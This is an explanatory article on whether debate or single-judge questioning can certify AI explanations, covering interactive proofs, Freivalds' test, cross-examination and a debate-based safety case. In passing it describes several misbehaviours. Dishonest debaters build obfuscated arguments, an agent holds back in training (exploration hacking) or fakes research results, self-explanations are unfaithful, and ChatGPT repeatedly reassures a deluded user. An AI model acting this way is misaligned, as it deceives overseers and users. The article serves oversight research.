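# Can debate or questioning certify that an AI's explanation is correct?

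## What it would mean to certify an explanation

AI systems now give people answers they could not have worked out themselves, along with reasons for those answers. To certify such an explanation is to accept it under a rule that keeps the rates of accepting false claims and rejecting true ones within stated limits. The judge who applies the rule is a person or a weaker AI that cannot determine alone whether the explanation is correct. The judge can question the AI or listen to a second AI attack its claims. Whether either method is enough is a question in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

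In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from a website about the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Price knew nothing of the problem's history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, a single prompt produced "what looked like a right solution". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the solution took about 80 minutes and writing it up as a paper took another 30.

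The problem concerns the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members n of a primitive set, which is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős and two co-authors conjectured in 1966 that this sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Lichtman of Stanford, capped the sum at about 1.399. Price sent the model's text to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. The underlying idea was sound, and *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof. The company Math Inc. has written a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

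Price could consult experts, but a judge who has only the model, or the model and an opponent, first needs to decide what a verdict of "accepted" would mean.

### Four meanings of a correct explanation

The verdict might mean only that the answer is true, for example that a conjecture holds. It might also mean that every step of the supporting explanation holds, where the supporting explanation is the reasons an AI gives for its answer, such as a proof or an argument from evidence. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a database of Erdős problems that AI has helped to "solve". Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT* reports that in most of those cases the AI had found a little-known existing solution or had offered a proof that was not quite right. A conjecture may still be true if its proof is faulty, but valid steps from true premises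 guarantee a true conclusion.

Even a computer's check applies only to a particular text. The Lean file confirms the theorem and the version of the proof that Math Inc. formalised, but not each line of what Price received.

A verdict could also concern how the AI reached its answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of an AI trained to determine which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. Suppose the AI names a breach and cites three contracts. A lawyer can read the contracts and check whether they support the charge, but this doesn't show whether they led the AI to make it. The contracts could prove the charge even if the AI had in fact reacted to the name of the industry. An AI's account of how it reached its own answer is a self-explanation, which is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Zhang, Foster and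 Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a plausible self-explanation need not be faithful, and that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can omit factors that biased the answer.

How a model reached its answer hardly matters for a theorem, because a valid proof is valid however its author found it, but it matters a good deal to an auditor who plans to use the same model on the next company. Some designs deliberately separate the explanation that justifies an answer from the account of how the model reached it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model finds the answer and a second system translates its convoluted solution into a form that a weaker checker can follow. Every step of the translation can be valid without showing how the first model found the answer.

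Finally, "accepted" might mean that the judge now understands why the answer is true. Tao (2026), in the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, separates the generation of a proof, its verification and its digestion. For Price's problem, he writes, AI tools made generation and verification extremely rapid, while digestion remained slow and needed expert human attention. Through digestion, the experts learned why the new method works, which a reader could fail to learn even after confirming every line of the Lean file. Earlier arguments in effect broke down a large number by repeatedly dividing out its largest prime factor. That procedure favours numbers whose largest prime factor is small, and this bias worsened the final bound by a constant factor. The new proof divides out a prime or a power of a prime chosen at random, with weights that remove the bias.

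### What the judge can do

The simplest arrangement is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can ask the AI to support a premise or an inference, present a counterexample, or request a test that the judge can run. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the claim stays fixed during the questioning, and revising it starts a new review. Otherwise the AI could retreat to a weaker claim with each question.

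Zhang and colleagues state that a passed check counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the AI answers. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* describes a case that did not meet this condition. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, came to believe over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a formula capable of taking down the internet. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times for a reality check, and it reassured him each time. The repeated reassurances added no evidence, because ChatGPT was no less likely to reassure him if the formula was worthless. Questions that only ask for clarification can point the judge towards something worth checking, but the answers are not evidence that the claim is correct.

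A check on a single step can meet that condition. Zhang and colleagues imagine a conference organiser who receives a schedule from an AI, along with the claim that it has no conflicts. A speaker named Lee appears in a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and in a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser asks whether Lee can attend both, compares the two entries with the fixed records, and finds the overlap without building a schedule of her own. That overlap is enough to disprove the claim. If the times had been compatible, she would have learned that Lee's two sessions do not clash, but very little about the rest of the programme.

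The judge may also have help deciding where to look. A critic is a second AI that reads the explanation and points to steps it thinks are wrong, and the judge decides whether each alleged flaw is real. A critic can raise false alarms, and an explanation may still be wrong when the critic reports no flaws. In a debate, one AI defends a claim, another attacks it or defends a rival claim, and the judge decides who has won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates that used human experts in place of the AIs. One expert honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Under the rules, the judge was told that exactly one of them was trying to be helpful and truthful.

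None of these arrangements lets the judge redo the work, which would take knowledge or time that the judge does not have. Zhang and colleagues call their aim "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the judge decides from checks on the content of the argument, with no access to the model's internal state. This restriction affects some of the four meanings more than others. Whether a step follows depends on the text in front of the judge, but whether a self-explanation is faithful depends on a computation that the judge never sees.

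### Soundness, completeness and why accuracy is not enough

The terms for certification come from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. Here the AI is the prover and the judge is the verifier. Soundness is the guarantee that the judge will rarely accept a false claim, whatever the AI says. Completeness is the guarantee that the judge will usually accept a true claim that the AI defends honestly.

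The soundness and completeness guarantees require different things of the AI. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially, and a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof. Either guarantee is easy to meet by itself, because a judge can avoid all soundness errors by rejecting everything, or all completeness errors by accepting everything.

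Suppose that a judge reviews 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 false, with these results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True claims (900) | 810 | 90 |
| False claims (100) | 10 | 90 |

The judge rejected 90 of the 900 true claims and accepted 10 of the 100 false ones, so both error rates on this batch are 10%. The judge's accuracy is 90%, since 900 of the 1,000 verdicts were right. A judge who accepts every claim without reading it would also be 90% accurate, with all 900 true claims judged correctly and all 100 false ones judged wrongly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a judge who catches 90% of false claims from one who catches none.

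The careful judge's 10% is not a certificate either. The ten false claims that got through may have something in common. Perhaps each came with a fifty-page argument, and the judge accepts arguments that long without checking them carefully. An AI that attached a fifty-page argument to every false claim would then get the same judge to accept all of them.

One reason to expect errors to gather in this way is that an AI trained on a judge's approval is rewarded for answers that look good to the judge. Barnes and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. This incentive is strongest where a misstatement would help win approval and the judge does not notice it. Zhang and colleagues note that AI judges can agree well with human preferences overall and still favour an answer for its length or position.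 A prover could exploit either bias. So if the AI has any influence over what future claims look like, the average error rate on past claims does not limit the error rate on future ones.

Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate. They planned to test any debate format that passed this threshold on harder questions and against more devious dishonest strategies, which is closer to what soundness requires.

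Zhang and colleagues call a review certified when it caps two probabilities. The first is the probability of accepting a false claim, and the cap must hold for each false claim separately, whatever strategy the AI uses. The second is the probability of rejecting a true claim from an honest AI. In one of their worked examples, the caps are 5% and 10%. These caps can be much smaller when a program does the verifying. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* includes a tier of tasks in which the soundness error, the probability of accepting a false claim, stays below one in eight million.

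Such caps describe the rule, but people can easily misread them as the chance that a particular accepted claim is false. In the table, the judge accepted 820 claims, of which 10 were false, a little over 1%. If the same judge, with the same 10% error rates, assessed 100 true claims and 900 false ones, the judge would accept 90 of each, and half of the accepted claims would be false. How far to trust an accepted claim therefore also depends on how often the AI makes false ones.

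### Three views and where they part

Supporters of debate hold that a well-designed debate can establish that a claim is correct, because an opponent as able as the claim's author will find any flaw and leave the judge a narrow point to decide. Barnes and colleagues add the condition that honest argument must have a systematic advantage over dishonest argument.

Zhang and colleagues hold that one judge needs no opponent, provided that the judge's checks have known error rates and the judge accepts only after enough of them have passed. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives a reason to do without the opponent. Using an opponent puts a powerful AI on the judge's side, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI deserves trust.

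The remaining view is that an explanation does not give the judge understanding just by surviving questioning. Someone can know that a claim withstood every challenge and still be unable to say why it is true. Tao uses the word "digestion" to mark this gap.

Much of the disagreement is about hidden flaws. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who makes up a very large, slightly flawed argument. The honest opponent may know that the argument contains a flaw but be unable to point to it. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues use, an argument counts as correct if nobody can point to a flaw in it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A judge working alone has a similar problem, since a few checks on a long argument can easily miss the one bad step.

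Approaches also differ in how they handle fallible judges. In classical interactive proofs, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas people get tired and make mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that an AI verifier near the limit of its competence may also reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones, so that completeness and soundness both fail. Debate is meant to reduce the judge's mistakes by narrowing the final question. Zhang and colleagues instead include those mistakes in the error limits, which requires knowing how often the judge errs.

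The views also differ on how to get from a correct answer to a correct explanation. A debate about which of two answers is correct decides only between the answers, and the winner's argument may contain a bad step that the loser never attacked. Checking individual steps comes closer to certifying the supporting explanation, but even a judge who confirms every step learns nothing about whether the AI's self-explanation is faithful.

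## The view that a well-designed debate can establish correctness

The case for debate starts from the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is right, a debater who starts with a false claim ends up defending a false point once the dispute has narrowed to something the judge can settle.

Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a picture game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. They can tell the judge anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice is honest and says that the photograph shows a cat, with its green eye at the centre of a small rectangle. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs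 another lie to defend the last one, and every lie has to fit the photograph. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues report that lying is "extremely difficult" once people know how to play, although they give no win rates. They add that a reader can believe this about cats and dogs and still doubt it about complex moral questions.

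### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to help the other hide a mistake.

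A developer would train an AI by having copies of it play this game against each other many times. Irving and colleagues hope that training ends near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. They also hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every such equilibrium, but they prove neither claim. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum aspect of the game without formalising or analysing it.

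Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is honest. This makes judging easier, because the judge can accept whatever both debaters agree on and look for evidence that one of them has lied, instead of weighing two whole cases. The assumption could be false, since both debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues answer that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy before a judge who makes this assumption, debaters who play optimally will be honest. A judge who faces two particular AIs still needs some reason to think that training taught them to play optimally.

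### One line of argument out of many

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob could reply that Bali is better, or that Alaska is cold in February. If he proposes Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All possible statements and replies form a tree, and each debate follows one path through it.

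Working backwards from the ends of the branches shows who ought to win. If the trip is three weeks away, the expedited passport arrives in time and Alice's objection fails. If she has no better objection to Bali, Alaska was the wrong answer. If the trip is only ten days away, her objection stands, and Bob does better to attack Alaska for the cold. Alaska is the right answer only if Alice has a good reply to everything Bob could say.

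The judge sees only one branch of the tree. That branch is still informative when the debaters are strong, because Bob chose the attack he expected Alice to be unable to answer, and Alice chose her best defence. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur judging which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game. A debater who changes answer halfway loses. If Alice responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would be admitting that Bali was better than Alaska. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply.

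### Why optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps H takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, H can answer only the questions in the class P, which are those that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If an AI proposes a solution x and H checks it, the range widens to NP, the questions for which every "yes" has a solution that H can check. With an opponent who replies y, Alice wins if there is an x that H accepts against every y. Longer debates settle longer statements of the same form:

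∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the statements that follow ∃ and Bob chooses those that follow ∀. Alice can guarantee a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false.

The theorem is that such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process over exponentially many steps.

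The proof depends on repeatedly halving a long computation. A computer with limited memory may run for an enormous number of steps, say 2^m, but a short text can record what its memory holds at any one moment. Suppose Alice claims that the computer ends by printing "yes". She writes down what its memory held at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and the two continue. After m rounds the disputed stretch is a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half must contain an error each time, so Bob can keep choosing such a half until he reaches a false step. If her claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob never reaches a false step.

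The same method works for counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. She splits the range and claims 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The judge checks only that 5 and 4 add up to 9. The count of 4 is right, so Bob disputes the 5. Alice now claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the 2. She claims one prime among 6 and 7 and another among 8, 9 and 10. Bob disputes the second claim, and two more rounds leave Alice claiming that 9 is prime, which the judge refutes by dividing 9 by 3. About 30 rounds would be enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes up to a billion.

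Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what a strong AI can be trained to answer. The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. The debaters must also be well matched, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

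A person judging in H's place might face a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics she does not know. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know what a "forgetful functor" is, but she can see that if such functors are unique, and each has exactly one "left adjoint", then the left adjoint of a particular one is unique too. Alice cannot switch to an earlier line, because she has already said where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements whose words they do not understand.

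### Cross-examination

Irving and colleagues found that an honest program won more debates when its lying opponent had to commit to one false answer in advance. In their experiment, two programs saw the whole image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could win with any wrong digit.

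Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This is probably because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest program could not show the judge the gap where a stroke of the 8 should have been.

In debates between people, debaters who changed their story usually did so by using an ambiguous term. Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who makes a claim that is true on one reading but supports the conclusion only on another reading, which makes it false. Suppose that Alice, in the debate about primes, had claimed 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". She could defend the count of 2 by saying that "between" includes 5, but then she has counted 5 twice and the total does not follow. If challenged on the addition, she could say that "between" excludes 5, but then the count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime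 left.

A single question would clear up the ambiguity in "between", but the ambiguities in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran were harder to pin down. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and the trapped air increased, which it does not. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the difference to someone who had never thought about it, and the explanation often failed.

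Their remedy is cross-examination. The honest debater questions copies of the opponent, taken from the moment the opponent made the ambiguous statement. The copies have no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so they cannot choose a reading that avoids the attack. If they answer consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that reading makes false, and if they contradict each other, shows the judge the contradiction. The judge does not see the questioning, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it. With a language model, a developer can make such a copy by deleting the later messages from the model's input. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes, including one in which a teammate who had left the room answers the question, but they had not tried that one.

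In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions for which even the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. The halving argument fails when the computer's memory holds more than the judge can read, because any summary short enough for the judge is ambiguous. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the liar what a single bit of the memory was at a given step. Answering such questions consistently commits the liar to one version of the computation, as if the liar had written it all down in advance. Barnes and colleagues warn that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

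### Doubly-efficient debate

An honest debater has to know the true midpoint of a computation with 2^m steps in order to name it. The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that a real AI could play the honest side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to succeed in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge must do far less work than either debater and may consult human judgement only a few times.

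Let A argue that the answer to a question is yes, let B argue that it is no, and let V be the verifier, who stands for the judge. A protocol has completeness c and soundness s, where c is above 1/2 and s is below it, if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is yes and A follows the protocol, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- When the answer is no and B follows the protocol, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

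When a judge questions a single AI, soundness has to hold without anyone helping the judge. Under this definition of debate, soundness holds whatever A does, but only if B follows the protocol honestly. If both debaters depart from the protocol, the definition sets no limit on the error.

In the main protocol, A writes out the whole computation behind its answer. B names one step it says is wrong and the earlier entries that step depends on. V reads those entries and checks only that step, accepting A's answer if the step is right and rejecting it otherwise. If A has written out a correct computation, B has no faulty step to name. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. B finds the faulty step by running the computation itself. So c is 1 and s is 0, and the number of times V consults human judgement stays constant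 however many steps A writes. An honest B would also catch a faulty step in an argument for a correct answer, so the protocol tests the explanation as well as the answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, and having experts read every page of every draft would be too expensive. With this protocol, a human rater would see only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

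Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to prefer two AIs to one. Classical interactive proofs let a weak verifier check anything in PSPACE with a single prover, but only for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Human judgement is more like a black box, which the verifier can consult but not inspect. When a computation relies on a black box, the classical theorems do not hold in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again.

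People also disagree with one another, so a second version of the protocol treats each human judgement as probabilistic. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study as clearly flawed and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would agree. If B disputes this, raters look at that study alone, and A wins if the share who agree with A is close enough to 3/4. Where the computation involves chance, A and B each supply a random number and the protocol combines them, so neither can choose the outcome. The 2018 paper had left open the problem that a liar could choose the "random" events so that every step looked plausible but the result was extremely unlikely.

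This version has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, which is poor for a single debate, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The theorem also needs a limit on how far small errors can build up. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times δ. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of K. With K equal to 1, the protocol as published takes about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The theorem therefore describes how the work required grows with the length of the task, and a practical design would have to use far fewer samples.

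These protocols cover every problem for which a person with enough time could check the AI's argument by reading it in full. The AI may produce both the solution and the argument for it. The protocols do not cover answers that an AI reaches through reasoning that cannot be written out at a manageable length for people to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if human judgement is reliably wrong about some questions. Giving both debaters unlimited power would let the protocols cover more problems, but it would bring back obfuscated arguments.

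After training, the debate still runs on each new problem, but without a person. The user trusts A's output if B points out no flaw.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate a judge must read. They consider a yes-or-no function f of an n-bit input. Two debaters take turns writing messages of any length, and the judge then reads some bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read under a protocol that lets the honest debater force the right verdict on every input.

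A simple case shows why the judge needs to read so few bits. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes f, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the result or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs. So DQC(f) is at most log₂ s + 3. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

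The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The suffix "/poly" means that the judge may also use a reference text of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length. O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n. Any problem in the class has a debate whose judge runs a check of polynomial size, but the judge need not run the whole check, because Alice and Bob can debate it as they did the circuit. Conversely, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places, so a polynomial amount of debate and reference text is enough to reproduce the verdict.

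Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. The judge must then read at least log₂ n bits of an n-bit input, and choosing bits at random saves at most about three. The proven upper limit rises with the size of the judge's check, but is only 43 bits for a check of a trillion gates.

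A bit in this theory is very different from a question to a human expert, who may need an hour to decide whether one study has a serious flaw. The theorem also goes back to assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the saving remains when the debaters have realistic limits, and whether it appears at all in debates between actual language models.

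### What a certificate from debate would look like

To apply any of this to a trained model, a developer would need evidence about the model as well as theorems about the game. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what that evidence would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company has trained the agent through debate to give correct answers, and the case for trusting it consists of four claims.

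The developer first has to show that the trained agent plays close to optimally. This requires evidence that models of realistic size can play that well, that training has converged, and that the agent has not been holding back. An agent could avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep training the opponent while leaving the agent unchanged. If the agent's score hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind.

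The next claim is that an agent playing this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Nobody has an answer key for such questions, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every branch of the argument and asks a judge about each one. For the claim to hold, the debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be mostly true.

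Obfuscated arguments would stop the debate from matching the full procedure. To prevent them, the sketch relies on a newer design called prover-estimator debate, which works only if the final answer stays stable when the probabilities fed into it change slightly. Unlike cross-examination, that design has no penalty for using one term in two senses, so debaters could again use the dodge from the iceberg debate. The full procedure's answers will be mostly true only if the human judges make no serious systematic errors and the AI that stands in for them during training imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

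The agent must also stay accurate after deployment. The developer keeps training it on debates about its answers and actions, and has to show that the updates are frequent enough to keep its error rate from drifting above a limit, ε.

The last claim is that an agent with error rate ε cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting. Buhl and colleagues assume the remaining errors are as harmful as if a hostile agent had planned them together. If ε is 1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the reset, about 10 of them will be bad on average, so the claim holds only if successful sabotage requires clearly more than 10 bad actions. As a further safeguard, another version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

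A limit of ε applies only to the average error rate, so it is weaker than the certificate Zhang and colleagues define. The restricted setting is meant to make the remaining errors tolerable. Where a single error could be disastrous, the last claim is false, because retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not think a strong argument of this kind was possible yet.

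## The view that one judge with measured checks needs no opponent

The guarantees for debate fail if neither debater plays honestly, and a judge may be unable to tell whether either does. Zhang and colleagues avoid assuming that at least one debater is honest by having the judge question a single AI and count only checks with known error rates. A test for matrix multiplication is the simplest example.

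### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) without multiplying them again. Suppose an AI claims that AB = C, where each matrix has d rows and d columns. The judge tosses a coin d times to make a list t of zeros and ones, works out Bt, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Ct. Because the test only multiplies matrices by lists, it takes about six million additions and multiplications when d is 1,000, while the full product takes about two billion.

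If the AI's product is right, the two results always match. If even one entry is wrong, they differ for at least half of the possible lists. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. With t = (0, 1), the judge gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so the error is detected. The results also differ for (1, 1), but they match for (1, 0) and (0, 0).

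The same happens with matrices of any size. Suppose an entry in column k of C is wrong, and every coin toss except the k-th is held fixed. Changing the k-th toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, in the row of the wrong entry, by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them reveals the mistake.

A false product passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, and five tests with a probability of at most 1/32. This holds even if the AI knows the method and has unlimited computing power, as long as it commits to C before the judge tosses the coins. The judge doesn't need to know how the AI found C. (In a zero-knowledge proof, a stricter kind of interactive proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.)

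The test works so well because even one wrong entry among a million affects half of the possible checks. Most claims have no test in which such a small error affects so many of the checks.

### How passed checks add up

Freivalds' test assumes that the judge does the arithmetic correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for a judge who makes mistakes. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a correctly run check, and let c be the chance that the judge runs the check correctly. A false claim is sure to fail if the judge runs the check correctly and the check catches the error, which happens with probability c(1 − q). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

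q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This formula assumes the worst case, in which every mistake by the judge lets a false claim pass. Strictly, q is an upper limit and c is a lower limit, and both must hold regardless of how the conversation has gone so far.

Before the review, the judge chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The judge accepts as soon as the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects at the first failed check or when the rounds run out. A rejection therefore doesn't mean the claim is false. Clarifying questions use up rounds without adding evidence.

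Suppose δ is 0.05, so the evidence has to reach 20. With Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If the judge runs nine in ten checks correctly, q̄ is 0.55 and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8. After five passes the evidence is 19.9, just below the threshold, and a sixth pass raises it to 36.

A gambling analogy shows why this rule keeps false acceptances below δ. The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all of it on each round. When the claim is false, the gambler wins a round with probability at most q̄, and a win multiplies the money by 1/q̄. Each bet is fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth never rises above £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above £1.

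The AI gains nothing by studying the earlier rounds and changing its strategy, because the next bet is still fair at best. The judge can also stop at any time, provided that she accepts only at the threshold. Statisticians call this running total a test supermartingale. A total of 20 doesn't make the claim 95% likely.

Every added check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. To pass a check, a true claim needs an adequate answer from the AI, which has probability at least a, and a judge who runs the check correctly, which has probability at least c. If a and c stay the same over n checks, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is (ac)ⁿ. With a perfect AI and the judge from the example, who is right nine times out of ten on each check, six checks hold false acceptances to 5% but guarantee a true claim only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of acceptance.

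The limit on false acceptances thus sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. In one example, Zhang and colleagues set q at 0.2 and assume the judge's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check as she tires. The limits are 10% for accepting a false claim and 20% for rejecting a true one. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both limits. With a less reliable judge or weaker checks, the minimum can exceed the maximum, in which case no number of checks meets both.

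### The schedule and the matrix

The conference schedule works this way. Suppose it has ten sessions. The organiser has to check that each session's speakers and room are available at the scheduled time, which makes 10 requirements. For each of the 45 pairs of sessions, she also has to check that neither the speakers nor the rooms clash, which adds 90. She writes out all 100 requirements before the conversation starts, so that the AI's answers cannot change what she checks.

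In each round she draws a requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the fixed records. A schedule with a single conflict violates one requirement in 100, so q is 0.99. If she runs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991 and each pass multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009. With δ at 0.05, she needs 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues give her a budget of 20 rounds, which can raise the evidence to only 1.2, so she will never accept any schedule, true or false.

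More time would not help her. At 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance that a conflict-free schedule passes all 332 checks is less than one in a quadrillion. To wrongly reject no more than 20% of conflict-free schedules, she would have to run more than 99.9% of her checks correctly. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be less work and would settle the matter if she made no mistakes, but that procedure has a different acceptance rule, so its error rate would need its own analysis.

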